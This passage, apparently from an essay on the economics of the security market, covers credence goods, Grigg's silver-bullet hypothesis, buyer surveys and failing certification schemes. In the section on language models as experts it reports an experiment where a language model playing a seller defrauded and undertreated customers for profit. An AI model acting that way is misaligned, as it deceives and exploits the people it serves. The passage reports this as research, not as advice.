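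When there was no safeguard, letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before raised trade from 45% to 63%, but undertreatment stayed about the same (56%). Buyers seem to have become more trusting without getting better service. Competition lowered prices by about two units and raised trade to 73%, but sellers undertreated 73% of the buyers with major problems, and the market produced only 13% of the possible gains. Customers can therefore be badly served even when trade is rising and prices are falling, so the growth in security spending that vendors point to does not alone show that buyers are well protected.

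The finding on reputation probably carries over to security. If anything, it understates the problem, because buyers in the experiment learned after every round whether their treatment had worked, and security buyers usually don't. The finding on liability is harder to apply. The experimenters enforced liability by making undertreatment impossible, but a real client has to prove undertreatment, so the safeguard that worked in the laboratory would be the hardest one for security buyers to get.

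Laboratory experiments also understate overtreatment, which occurred in 2% to 6% of the relevant cases in the basic version. Dulleck and colleagues give reasons why it is more common in medicine. Doctors often cannot set their own prices, a doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis and fears a lawsuit will do more to be safe, and insured patients don't pay the bill. Security companies usually set their own prices, but their diagnoses are uncertain too, and the employee who approves the purchase is rarely spending their own money. Schneider (2006), a field study of car repairs that Dulleck and colleagues describe, found all three kinds of fraud in real shops. Erlei cites a study of computer repairs for insured customers by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) as further evidence that experts exploit what their customers don't know.

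### Language models as the expert

Software increasingly makes the diagnosis, and Erlei ran the same kind of market with a language model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the expert's role. Four experts competed for four consumers in a single round. The costs and values were the same as in the earlier experiment, except that an expert without customers earned nothing.

When language models played both experts and consumers, no consumer approached an expert in any market without liability. The experts set prices too high for a wary buyer and chose to defraud customers unless their instructions gave them a different aim, such as caring about the consumer's payoff. Without liability, markets of human experts and consumers (300 of each, recruited online) did better than the language models' markets, because the experts were more honest than pure self-interest would make them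 and the consumers were more trusting. Liability also improved the human markets, but verifiability again did not.

When human consumers faced language-model experts instead of human ones, the market as a whole generally did worse, but the experts earned more. In one version, Erlei gave the model 300 records of earlier choices by human consumers. Under verifiability, the model then set the sort of prices that the theory recommends and attracted more consumers, but undertreated them on a large scale.

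Human experts could also hand their decisions to the model, and most did, particularly when they could choose its objective. Many had it maximise the joint payoff of expert and consumer. When consumers could see the objective, they went to these experts, and the market did very well even without liability, better than the all-human market. These gains disappeared when the objective was hidden from consumers.

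Newer models may behave differently, and these were one-round games with small stakes. The results are still relevant to security companies that let software recommend how much of their own product a client should buy. In the earlier experiment, a quarter of the human sellers treated everyone properly without any rule requiring it, but a program instructed to maximise revenue may not. Publishing the program's objective would help only if clients could believe it. Erlei guaranteed in the experiment that the stated objective was the real one, whereas a security company's client would have to trust the company.

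## Whether sellers know more than buyers

In Akerlof's lemons model, the seller knows the quality of what he is selling. A car owner has driven his car for years, and keeps it if it is worth more than the market price. But a firewall vendor may know no more than its customers about whether its product prevents losses, an objection Grigg raised in 2008. In that case, a remedy that makes sellers reveal what they know won't help.

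### Two ignorant parties

Grigg's first hypothesis is that buyers of security goods do not know enough to make rational decisions, which he regards as uncontroversial. Other writers concluded from this that security is a market for lemons, but he objects that buyers' ignorance does not imply that sellers are informed. His second hypothesis is that sellers also lack the information they need "to make a credible selling decision". Attackers depart from the vendor's model of an attack as readily as from the customer's, and a vendor needs to know only enough about its product to sell it. Buyers and sellers are also hard to separate, since a manager who recommends a product to the board is buying from the vendor and selling to the directors.

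Grigg admits that he knows of no study that tested whether sellers know more than buyers, and his evidence for H2 is thin. He quotes the security researcher Ravi Sandhu, who wrote that "we are completely clueless about what is good enough". But Sandhu was writing about how much security a business needs, and a vendor could be clueless about that while knowing that its product fails half its tests. Grigg also points to contracts that disclaim any fitness for the customer's purpose, but a vendor that knew its product was bad would write the same disclaimer. His argument about attackers is the strongest of these, but it concerns only what a product will achieve and doesn't show that vendors are ignorant of how they built it.

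Grigg then sorts markets in a table by who is informed. He had published an earlier version in *Markets in Imperfect Information* (2006), a post on his blog, Financial Cryptography.

| | Buyer knows | Buyer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Seller knows | Ordinary goods | "Lemons", such as used cars |
| Seller does not know | "Limes", such as insurance | "Silver bullets", such as security |

Insurance is the reverse of used cars because the customer knows more about his own risk than the insurer does. Software engineers use "silver bullet" for a product that people present as effective without any rational grounds. H3 classes security as a silver bullet. In a footnote, Grigg concedes that economists have not distinguished carefully between lemons and silver bullets, and that there may be no real difference.

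### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

To explain how people choose when they trade in such markets, Grigg draws on Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which models employers who cannot see how productive an applicant is.

Suppose half of all workers are worth $100,000 to an employer over a contract and the other half are worth $200,000. Education makes neither group more productive. A year of it costs a less able worker $50,000 in money and effort, and a more able one $25,000. Employers happen to believe that anyone with three years of education is worth $200,000 and anyone with less is worth $100,000, and they pay accordingly. A less able worker would have to spend $150,000 to gain $100,000, so he doesn't study. A more able worker spends $75,000 for the same gain, so he does. The employers' belief therefore proves correct, and they keep hiring by it.

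Any requirement between two and four years would confirm employers' expectations in the same way. Such a requirement can also leave everybody worse off. Without the signal, employers would pay each worker the average of $150,000. With a three-year requirement, the abler workers keep $125,000 after their costs and the others get $100,000.

In security, Grigg expects buyers to settle on some product or certificate as the mark of a well-protected firm and to keep believing in it because nothing that happens contradicts them. This leads to his hypothesis H4, that buyers choose for reasons that have little to do with protection. Spence's employers eventually learn how productive their workers are, but security buyers mostly don't learn how well protected they are, so a worthless signal can last longer in security. Attackers also work to get round whatever most firms have bought, which has no counterpart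 in Spence's job market.

Spence fits Grigg's table less well than this suggests. In Spence's example, education works as a signal because workers know how hard they find studying, so the sellers of labour are informed. A reader commenting on the 2006 post made much the same point, quoting an encyclopedia's account of the model. Grigg relies on Spence's remark that an applicant may not know what the job will be like, but that is different from not knowing one's own ability. Spence's market is therefore closer to the lemons corner of the table. The more general point that a belief can last for years if no evidence contradicts it does apply to security.

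### Why firms buy what other firms buy

Grigg thinks bad publicity often costs a breached firm more than the theft itself. So he proposes in H5 and H6 that firms buy security mainly to avoid being blamed by competitors, and absorb the direct costs of theft.

He imagines three firms that each use a different security product. Each can be blamed for lacking the other two. A firm that buys all three avoids this blame, and if the products cost less than the blame, the others follow until every firm owns the same set. The industry calls this set "best practices". New products are hard to add because every firm in the group would have to buy them, and old ones are rarely dropped because no firm wants to be the first without them.

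Fear of blame can keep firms from switching to a better product. Suppose a breach costs a firm $100,000 directly, plus $500,000 in blame if the firm did not have the standard product. The standard product leaves a 4% chance of a breach each year, and a rival at the same price leaves 2%. A firm with the standard product expects to lose $4,000 a year, but if it switches alone, it expects to lose 2% of $600,000, or $12,000. Switching alone would pay only if the blame cost less than the $100,000 direct loss. If all firms had the better product, each would expect to lose $2,000, and a firm that went back to the old one would expect to lose $24,000. Either product can therefore be the standard, and an industry that has settled on the worse one will tend to keep it.

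In this example, only the onlookers who assign blame need to be ignorant. The vendor of the better product knows it is better, and so does the firm that rejects it. So H5 could be true even if H2 is false, and evidence that firms herd is not evidence that vendors know nothing.

### Where the predictions differ

If vendors know how good their products are, those with better products should want buyers to compare them and should be willing to promise payment if their own product fails. Suppose a strong product leaves a 2% chance of a breach each year and a weak one leaves 4%, and a vendor promises $1,000 to any customer who suffers a breach. The promise costs the strong vendor an average of $20 per customer a year and the weak vendor $40, so the strong vendor can afford it more easily. If neither vendor knows which product it has and each thinks the two are equally likely, both expect to pay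 $30. The promise may still be useful as insurance, but it no longer helps buyers identify the better product.

If neither buyers nor sellers know how good security products are, products and spending should converge on a common list, and vendors should compete on persuasion. Grigg suggests asking vendors what they would most like from their competitors. If they want each other's threat databases, those databases probably contain useful knowledge, which would count against his view that sellers don't know either, whereas wanting customer lists would support it.

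Other observations, such as falling quality, fit both accounts. In the earlier example of a strong and a weak security product, the strong vendors left because buyers paid $28 for something that cost $30 to supply. They would have left whether or not they knew their product was strong.

An experiment that Grigg proposed later has a similar weakness. In *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (Financial Cryptography, 2010), he suggested asking buyers and sellers similar questions and checking whether suppliers' claims correlate with the rate of incidents. A lack of correlation would show that the claims are uninformative. But claims are also uninformative in a market for lemons, where sellers do know the quality, because sellers of bad products copy the claims of honest sellers. To test whether sellers know more than buyers, a researcher would have to find out what vendors believe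 privately, for example from their internal test results.

### What buyers say about their own protection

The 2010 post was a response to *The Value Of Corporate Secrets* (2010), a Forrester Consulting study paid for by Microsoft and RSA, which both sell security products. In late 2009, Forrester surveyed 305 organisations online, all with more than 5,000 employees, in the United States, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. The quarter of firms with the most valuable information reported about 60 security incidents over two years, and the quarter with the least valuable reported about 14. Yet the two groups rated their security controls almost equally, at 2.5 and 2.6 on a scale where 2 means somewhat effective and 3 means very effective. Ratings also differed little when Forrester compared firms by spending or by number of incidents, and it concluded that most firms do not know whether their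 security programmes work.

This goes a little further than the figures support. Firms with more valuable information attract more thieves, and these firms also dealt with 60% more outside companies, so they could have more incidents even with equally good controls. About 23 of the 40 or so incidents that an average firm reported were lost phones, lost laptops, and emails or posts that gave away information by accident, and a firm with more phones will lose more of them. Still, a rating that is the same for nearly every firm is of little use to a reader, and Financial Cryptography took the result as support for H1. Grigg accepted that the survey could not settle what sellers know, since Forrester had asked only buyers.

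He also claimed to have predicted Forrester's finding that compliance drives security budgets. Almost 90% of respondents agreed that compliance was the main driver of their data security, but they reported spending only slightly less of their budgets on it (39%) than on other protection of sensitive information (41%). This gives some support to H5, but not to the view that firms buy security only to avoid blame.

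More recent surveys show similar confidence. Expert Insights' *Confident, Better Funded, Still Breached* (2026) reports the company's own survey of 250 US security leaders in December 2025. In it, 90% were confident in their controls and 63% had suffered a breach in the past year, so at least 53% were both confident and breached. Halcyon's *The Ransomware Gap in the AI Era* (2026) covers 100 senior security executives, of whom 99% were confident that they could detect an attack and 49% had suffered one. Halcyon sells protection against ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment), so it benefits if readers distrust the protection they already have.

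If experience rarely corrects buyers' beliefs, we would expect executives to be highly confident even after a breach. These executives could also be judging their controls by the attacks that failed, or they may not like to tell a surveyor that they are doing their job badly. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show how many breaches the same firms would have had with worse controls. Security leaders express more doubt when the question is narrower. In *The visibility black hole*, a survey by another vendor, Panaseer, 42% of them said their biggest concern about their controls was not being able to see how well they work.

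Halcyon also asked about endpoint detection and response, software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. It found that 98% of the executives used it but only 25% trusted it to defend them. This gap is the most direct sign of herding in these surveys. But a firm may also sensibly keep a tool that catches some attacks without trusting it to stop ransomware by itself.

### Interviews with buyers and vendors

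Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) is the largest attempt to study both sides of the market. Joseph Hubback interviewed more than 100 people for it between April and September 2020. About half were chief information security officers, who run security at large organisations, and the others included vendors, testers and regulators. Garrison Technology, which funded his time, sells to highly secure government customers as well as private firms, so it would probably benefit if buyers demanded the deeper testing that the study recommends.

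Nine in ten interviewees thought that security technology was less effective than it needs to be. None referred to a common definition of effectiveness, and many said they had not thought about the question before. One technology chief guessed that 80% of organisations do not really check whether a tool does its job, 19% check to some extent, and 1% test it fully. Other interviewees broadly agreed. The CISO of a telecommunications company put the cost of each detailed set of tests at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

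More than half of the CISOs volunteered that they rely on advice from peers. If the guess is roughly right, most of those peers have not tested the product, and a recommendation can spread through the whole industry without anyone checking it. Debate Security also found that CISOs can satisfy their employers by "sticking with the herd", and that those who demand more evidence than other firms do face extra cost and delay. A financial services chairman described boards' attitude as making sure "you are in the pack".

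Herding on products should make it hard for new vendors to compete, and several interviewees said that it does. Yet Geer (2018) reports that venture capital funds put $3.1 billion into 279 new security vendors in 2016 alone, and says this proliferation was perhaps a foreseeable consequence of the market Grigg described. It fits Grigg's account only if firms converge on the same kinds of product, such as firewalls, but buy each kind from many different vendors.

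The study gives mixed evidence on whether vendors know more than buyers. Hubback blames an information asymmetry in the vendors' favour. He suggested this explanation to interviewees after his open questions, and everyone who saw a problem with the technology agreed, but agreement with a suggested explanation is weak evidence for it. One interviewee said that some vendors notice that their more secure products sell badly and move engineers to products that will sell, so those vendors evidently know which of their products are more secure. But another vendor, when asked, did not know which certificates it had. A couple of CISOs had noticed shortcuts in vendors' code that the vendors' own leaders could not see. In such a company the programmers know about shortcuts that the salesman does not, and he may sincerely believe what he tells customers.

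Vendors are also mixed in their willingness to be compared. Debate Security reports that vendors naturally resist assessment because they fear testers will expose flaws or trade secrets. But 21 vendors took part in a test by MITRE, a non-profit organisation, which ran the same simulated attack against each product. They knew the attack in advance, and MITRE did not rank them. Woods (2023) found that vendors offered warranties with 23% of the endpoint products for which the research firm Gartner collects ratings. Customers rated the products with warranties higher, at 4.81 against 4.46, but the protection itself is mostly hidden from them. Debate Security adds that insurers back such warranties on the basis of marketing material. A bad vendor could therefore get one as easily as a good vendor, in which case a warranty would not be evidence of quality.

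### What a vendor can know

The two accounts are easier to reconcile if one specifies what the vendor knows. It knows how much it spent on testing, which reported flaws it has not fixed and, as with Secustick, whether a feature exists at all. The lemons model applies to these points because the seller knows more about them than the buyer does.

A vendor sees more evidence of how much its product reduces losses than any one customer does. But customers hide breaches, and a vendor that hears of a moderate number cannot tell whether it has a strong product with careless customers or a weak one with careful customers. Even a good record does not show that a product will keep working. Ross Haleliuk, a security entrepreneur who has revived Grigg's essay, argues in *Ross Haleliuk*, an interview on the Cyber Thoughts podcast, that neither buyers nor sellers can guarantee this.

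Some vendors come close to this middle position themselves. An article in Enterprise Times by Becrypt, a British security company, argues that the market is one for lemons. It then says that sellers, too, often lack the information they would need to defend their claims. (Becrypt's chief executive was one of Hubback's interviewees, so the two sources are not fully independent.)

Vendors also do not know some things that they could easily find out. The makers of the encrypted sticks that SySS opened could have found the flaw by examining their own software. Customers would not have noticed the effort, so hidden quality probably causes some of the ignorance that Grigg describes.

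How much anyone can know also depends on how often attacks succeed. Grigg compares Barings, a bank that seemed secure until a single breach ruined it, with Visa, which has millions of breaches a year and remains solid. Visa can learn from its losses which defences reduce fraud, but neither a firm that expects one serious intrusion in 25 years nor its supplier can do the same. Grigg even advises organisations not to suppress attacks so thoroughly that they can no longer observe them, though a firm that a single breach could ruin may reasonably reject this advice.

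### Why the remedies differ

When a vendor knows its product's weaknesses, a rule requiring it to disclose unfixed flaws or missing features helps buyers directly. A warranty can also help if its terms cost a bad vendor more than a good one. But a duty to disclose known flaws may backfire when the vendor could find flaws but hasn't looked, because a vendor that never looks has nothing to disclose. Outside testers, or liability for flaws that a reasonable search would have found, would give it a reason to look.

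When nobody knows how much a product reduces losses, somebody has to produce that information. Grigg suggests sharing records of attacks, paying people who find a way in, and setting up decoy networks to watch what attackers do. Firms have little reason to share their records unless the law requires it. Grigg expects these measures to turn silver bullets into lemons at first, because one side would learn before the other. The usual remedies for lemons would start to work only then. Using those remedies earlier adds costs without revealing anything, because the information does not yet exist.

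He is particularly wary of regulators who respond by recommending a better list of best practices. Firms keep their own defences secret, so a regulator is often the only party that sees many of them. It combines these defences into a common framework and gives that to the firms, which then have even less reason to try something different. An auditor who checks a firm against such a framework learns whether the firm has the same defences as the others.

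## Certificates and audits paid for by the vendor

An auditor who checks a firm against a common framework is a kind of certifier, a third party that examines a product or organisation and states that it meets a standard. Insurers relied on certifiers long before computers. High-pressure steam boilers spread after about 1800 and often exploded, so insurers and others devised procedures for inspecting them. In 1894 William Merrill founded Underwriters' Laboratories, which began by testing fire doors and fire extinguishers for the insurance industry. Anderson and Fuloria tell this history in *Certification and Evaluation* before explaining why certification has gone less well in computer security.

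### When a certificate is worth believing

A certifier helps buyers only if it can see something they cannot and would lose something by passing a bad product. Buyers can seldom check either condition, so the certificate is itself partly a credence good, and buyers can be as wrong about the certifier as about the product.

The earlier example of a strong and a weak security product, worth $60 and $20 a year to a customer, shows what a good certifier can do. Without one, buyers offered $28 and the strong vendors left. Now suppose that a laboratory tests products for a fee of $5 per customer per year, and that a strong product passes nine times in ten and a weak one only once in ten. A vendor that keeps applying until it passes expects to pay

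5/0.9 = $5.56 for a strong product, and 5/0.1 = $50 for a weak one.

If buyers trust the certificate, it raises the price from $20 to $60. Strong vendors gain from that, but a weak vendor would spend $50 to earn an extra $40, so only strong vendors apply. The certificate then works as a signal that lets buyers tell the products apart.

Suppose a second laboratory charges the same fee but passes every strong product and six in ten weak ones. A weak vendor now pays $8.33 on average to get a certificate. If buyers can't tell the two laboratories' certificates apart, every product ends up with one, buyers go back to offering $28, and the strong vendors leave as before, but now they have paid for a test too. Strong vendors also have little reason to stay with the strict laboratory, because the lenient one saves them 56 cents and spares them the risk of a failed test.

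The example treats each attempt as independent. In practice, a vendor that fails may fix the problems the laboratory found and resubmit a better product, which is the purpose of certification. It may also take the unchanged product to another laboratory, and buyers see the same certificate in both cases.

### From a government evaluator to commercial laboratories

In the United States, the government began as both the evaluator and the main customer. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces this arrangement to a 1970 report by a Defense Department task force chaired by Willis Ware. The report recommended that experts acting for the head of the responsible agency inspect any computer that handled classified information. This recommendation became the basis of the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, which graded systems from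 C1 up to A1. The government required an Orange Book certificate for computers that held secrets at more than one classification level, which created a market for certified computers.

Engineers at the National Computer Security Center, a division of the National Security Agency, examined the products. They had little reason to be lenient, because their own government would be using the machines. But a vendor needed a government sponsor to enter the process, which often took two to three years. By then, the certified product was well behind what other customers could buy.

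The European answer was a scheme called ITSEC. Government laboratories evaluated products only at the highest levels, and vendors paid commercial laboratories, regulated by the government, to evaluate the rest. After the Cold War this model prevailed in an international scheme, the Common Criteria. The Common Criteria also let the writer of a "protection profile" specify which threats a type of product should resist, so that laboratories could evaluate smart cards or firewalls as well as military computers. The United States has a separate standard for cryptographic equipment, FIPS 140, which has four levels and also uses commercial laboratories. In both schemes a government body still issues the certificate, but it relies on the laboratory's report.

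The authorities hoped for more evaluated products at lower cost, and the number of evaluations did rise. Jackson's *The Common Criteria* cites a study by the computer scientist Richard Smith that counted 129 evaluations under national and international schemes in 2004 and 240 in 2006. But a typical Common Criteria evaluation could take two years and cost $250,000, so it was hardly faster than one under the Orange Book.

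### Shopping for a lenient laboratory

A vendor that chooses its laboratory will tend to prefer one that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complain that their standards have lost them business. The designers of the Common Criteria foresaw this and had national authorities license the laboratories, so that a lax one could lose its licence. Neither Murdoch and colleagues nor Anderson and Fuloria knew of any laboratory that had lost its licence, even though other people later found security holes in products that laboratories had passed.

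Anderson and Fuloria give an example of why a government might hesitate to challenge a laboratory it has licensed. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany objected to French proposals for digital tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel, because they thought the design insecure. The French side wrote a protection profile that suited its own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain could then either accept the French design and some loss of road safety, or challenge the evaluation and damage confidence in its own licensed laboratories. Britain accepted the design. Withdrawing a licence would be even more awkward, because it would cast doubt on every certificate based on that laboratory's work.

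Licensing can also hide differences between certifiers. Several competing companies sell the English school-leaving exam, the A-level, and schools enter their pupils for the one they think easiest. The government regulates all the companies, so universities are reluctant to treat one company's grades as worth less than another's. Licensing can likewise hide the difference between the strict and the lenient laboratory in the example above if both hold a licence and their reports lead to the same government certificate.

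The threat of losing a licence does not deter a laboratory if outsiders cannot find out which laboratory did the work. The protection profile for PIN entry devices, which shops use to read payment cards, required that tampering with one cost at least $25,000. Murdoch and his co-workers showed that a criminal could cut a small hole in the case of one model, the Ingenico i3300, and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried card details and PINs without encryption. A compartment at the back had room for the recording equipment. When they asked who had evaluated the device, they could not get the laboratory's name or a copy of the report.

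A licensed laboratory had evaluated the device, but no government body had reviewed the result or issued a certificate. The British banks' trade association ran the scheme and called the devices "Common Criteria evaluated", which few people would distinguish from "certified". GCHQ, the agency in charge of the Common Criteria in Britain, disclaimed responsibility. Banks cited certification in court against customers who disputed a payment, and often withheld the reports an expert would need to contest it.

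### What the stated scope leaves out

Even a strict laboratory examines only what the vendor submits. IBM's 4758, a device in which banks keep their cryptographic keys, was the first product to reach level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140. Its hardware had layers of tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. The evaluation did not cover the IBM software that decides which keys may leave the device.

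The attack on that software exploited its support for older, short keys. An attacker could find a short key by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001. The device would release a long key only if another long key encrypted it. But a long key consists of two halves, each the length of a short key, and the software did not bind the halves together. The attacker could therefore have the device make two short keys, work out both, and join them into a long key that the device accepted. The device would then release the bank's keys encrypted under this long key, which the attacker knew. According to Anderson and Fuloria, most of IBM's customers had not realised that the certificate covered only the hardware.

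Software vendors narrow the scope in similar ways. Microsoft obtained an evaluation of Windows NT for workstations without disks, a configuration that few customers would have wanted. A certificate also applies to a particular version, so it is poorly suited to an operating system whose vendor issues security updates every month. In 1970 Ware's group asked for inspections of each installed system and periodic recertification, but the Orange Book, FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria certify only the design.

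Sometimes a certification test leaves out an important attack. American standards for high-security locks specified how long a lock must resist picking but did not mention "bumping", where an intruder inserts a cut-down key and taps it with a soft hammer. Most high-security locks on the market turned out to be easy to open with bumping and similar techniques. Anderson and Fuloria say the vendors had in effect written the standards and tested against threats they could handle. One of these standards came from Underwriters' Laboratories, so a certifier that began by working for insurers can also come to favour vendors.

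*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) describes a flaw in how chips from the German manufacturer Infineon made RSA keys. Such chips are the kind of equipment that certification is supposed to examine most closely. The security of an RSA key depends on two large prime numbers that nobody can guess, but Infineon's software library chose primes of a special form, which left far fewer possibilities. Anyone who had the public half of a key could compute the private half. On one processor core, this would take less than three months for a 1,024-bit key and less than 100 years for a 2,048-bit key, and an attacker can split the work among many machines. The flaw, known as ROCA, affected devices with FIPS 140 and high-level Common Criteria certificates, including identity cards and passports. The code dated from 2012 at the latest, so it had been in use for about five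 years when the flaw came to light.

Individual failures are weak evidence of whether certified products are better on average. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2024), in *sec-certs*, wrote software to process tens of thousands of certification documents and matched certified products to the US government's public database of vulnerabilities. They found that products certified against certain security requirements had fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This suggests that parts of the process may do some good, although careful vendors may choose the more demanding requirements, and researchers do not search all products equally hard. The project, which also collects FIPS 140 certificates, can help identify which other certified products contain the same chip after a discovery like ROCA. This is otherwise hard to work out because the certificates refer to one another in ordinary prose.

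### Seals that attract the wrong sites

A certificate can be a sign of worse security. Suppose that 90 of 100 websites are safe and 10 are unsafe, and that 18 safe sites and 5 unsafe ones buy a seal of approval. Of the 23 sites with a seal, 5 (22%) are unsafe, compared with 5 of the 77 without one (about 6%). The seal is a bad sign here because half of the unsafe sites bought it and only a fifth of the safe ones did. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if safe sites are more likely than unsafe ones to have it.

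Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on real seals. He took about half a million of the most popular websites from an internet provider's list and noted which held a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose programs visited websites automatically. The programs gave each web form its own email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed any software a site offered to check it for spyware.

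| | With TRUSTe seal | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Not trustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share not trustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

The untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely to hold a seal as the trustworthy ones. The difference remained after Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail an automatic test.

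TRUSTe gave dubious sites little reason to stay away. It relied largely on applicants' accounts of their own practices, collected its fees from the sites it certified, and had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. Its terms prohibited users from relying on its certificates. A site that sends its visitors junk mail probably gains more from looking trustworthy than an honest site does.

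Edelman's measure has weaknesses. He sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed, and the company tested for spam and spyware, while TRUSTe's seal concerned how a site disclosed and used personal information. TRUSTe (2006) raised the second point in reply to an earlier version of the paper. It added that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Of four sites Edelman had singled out, it said, one had never held a seal and was on the membership list by mistake, two had left the programme, and the fourth would have to submit its software for a separate certification. The dispute over what the seal covered is again about scope, and Edelman answers in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that most users would side with SiteAdvisor if it warned them about a site TRUSTe had approved. That seems right, since few visitors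 would read a "trust" seal as a statement about privacy notices alone.

Edelman also expected the membership to get worse over time, because a certifier needs good members at first to build a reputation that later members can exploit. If visitors learn slowly, a seal can remain profitable long after it stops being informative. By his measure, none of TRUSTe's 28 sites was untrustworthy in January 1998, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 sites two years later and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures assume that sites behaved in earlier years as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

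A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better. It examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local chapter of the Better Business Bureau. Of its 287 sites in the sample, 3 were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 expected if its members were average. A result that good would occur by luck about 7% of the time, so the evidence in its favour is modest. Edelman writes that the favourable result also holds among sites with forms or downloads, but his table shows a negative association between the seal and trustworthiness there, which is not statistically significant. The stricter seal attracted few customers, with 631 certificates issued in all. Applicants faced a backlog, and BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new members.

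Some seal providers did test the sites they certified, with automatic scans every day or week. In *Clubbing Seals* (2014), Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues examined ten of these providers, which charged between $84 and $2,388 a year and together had at least 8,302 customers. They matched 2,238 sealed sites to unsealed sites of the same category and similar popularity, and compared nine signs of careful or careless security. Only three differed by more than chance would explain, and the unsealed sites did better on two of those. For example, 11.9% of the unsealed sites protected their forms against requests forged by other websites, compared with 6.4% of the sealed ones.

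They then asked 1,000 sealed sites for permission to attack them, and nine agreed. The researchers spent at most eight hours on each and found severe flaws in seven. In three of the four online shops among them, they could order goods at any price they chose. When they wrote to one certified shop for permission, it returned a database error because their message contained an apostrophe. Nine volunteers are a small and unusual sample, and the researchers did not attack unsealed sites for comparison, so the test does not show that seals make security worse. It does show that a site could carry a seal and still have severe flaws, which a shopper would not expect.

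Finally, they tested the scanners themselves by building a shop with twelve known flaws and buying seals or using free trials from eight providers. Two providers found none of the flaws, and the best found five of the eleven it claimed to look for. Three ordinary commercial scanners found five, five and six of eleven.

When a scan did find a problem, most providers gave the site a few days to fix it before hiding the seal. To shoppers, the site then looked like one that had never bought a seal. But an attacker who checked the page's code every day could see that the seal had vanished and choose that site as a target. Over two months, Van Goethem and colleagues saw seals appear or disappear on 333 sites.

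### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

Companies that sell online services to other companies usually show them a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate as evidence of security. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and certification bodies audit organisations against it. In both cases the audited company pays for the audit and largely decides which of its systems are audited.

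The audited company wants the report mainly to show its customers. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* explains that a report can determine whether a company wins a contract with a large firm or a government. The customer's purchasing manager often needs to show that the company has a report but gains little by reading it closely, much as the firms Grigg describes buy the standard product to avoid blame. The company therefore wants to pass quickly, and the purchasing manager may be content if it does.

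Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, promised to use AI agents to get companies through compliance in days instead of weeks or months. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former client accused it of selling compliance reports that clients had not earned. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the accusation as fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and audit firms that rubber-stamped the results. The accuser's own post, DeepDelver's *Delve*, also alleges that Delve hosted public pages listing security measures its clients had never put in place.

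Delve disputed this. According to Blasting News' *Delve si separa da Y Combinator* (2026), it called the posts a smear campaign built on selected screenshots and data taken out of context, and said a security firm it had hired confirmed that the attack was malicious. It also offered clients reworked reports, free audits and penetration tests (simulated attacks). Its chief executive apologised, saying the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standards, without admitting fraud. On 4 April its chief operating officer announced that Delve had parted ways with Y Combinator, an early investor in the company.

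According to the accusation, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were 99.8% identical. That alone would not prove fabrication, because such reports contain a lot of standard text and companies that use the same software may well have similar controls. It would be much stronger evidence if the identical parts included the results of tests that an auditor should have run separately for each client. The charges remain allegations from an anonymous source. It took a leak to raise the question for up to 494 companies and their customers, as one would expect of a credence good. IANS notes that if the certificates are flawed, the legal exposure may fall on the companies that relied on them.

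### What certification does achieve

Smith, whose study of evaluations Jackson reports, had worked on them at a security company and knew their faults. He still thought that evaluations produce more secure products, and told Jackson that the current system "isn't good, but it's better than nothing". An outsider who examines a product for months finds mistakes, and a vendor that needs the certificate has to fix them before it can sell, so the product improves even if buyers learn nothing from the certificate. TRUSTe claimed that every site had to change something before certification. If that is accurate, its weak scheme had the same benefit.

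A certificate can also exclude the worst products. A product like Secustick, which encrypted nothing, would rarely pass an evaluation of its encryption, and in Akerlof's model a higher minimum quality keeps more of the good products on the market. Some buyers, mainly governments, say they will consider only certified products, and a small vendor with no reputation can then compete for their business by passing the same test as a large one.

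Many vendors seem to doubt that certification is worthwhile. Smith looked at 860 product evaluations between 1984 and 2005 and found that only 30% of the vendors had ever had more than one product evaluated. Since 2002, 49% of participating vendors appeared to have dropped out, even after he allowed for mergers and bankruptcies. He also found that US agencies could fairly easily evade the rule requiring them to buy evaluated products. If a certificate were a strong signal of quality, good vendors would have more reason to have more products evaluated.

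### Changing who chooses, who checks and who pays

Several proposals would take the choice of certifier away from the vendor. The most direct is for the party that relies on the certificate to choose and pay for it, as insurers did with Underwriters' Laboratories and the US government did under the Orange Book. Anderson and Fuloria recommend this for industrial control systems, such as those that run refineries. The plant's owner buys the equipment, knows it well and bears the loss if a saboteur gets in, so the certifier only has to reveal what the vendor knows and the owner does not. Shell had already agreed to push for certificates from one private testing firm, Wurldtech, in its purchasing. They expect regulation of the certifiers themselves to make things worse. (ABB, which makes control systems, funded Fuloria's research.)

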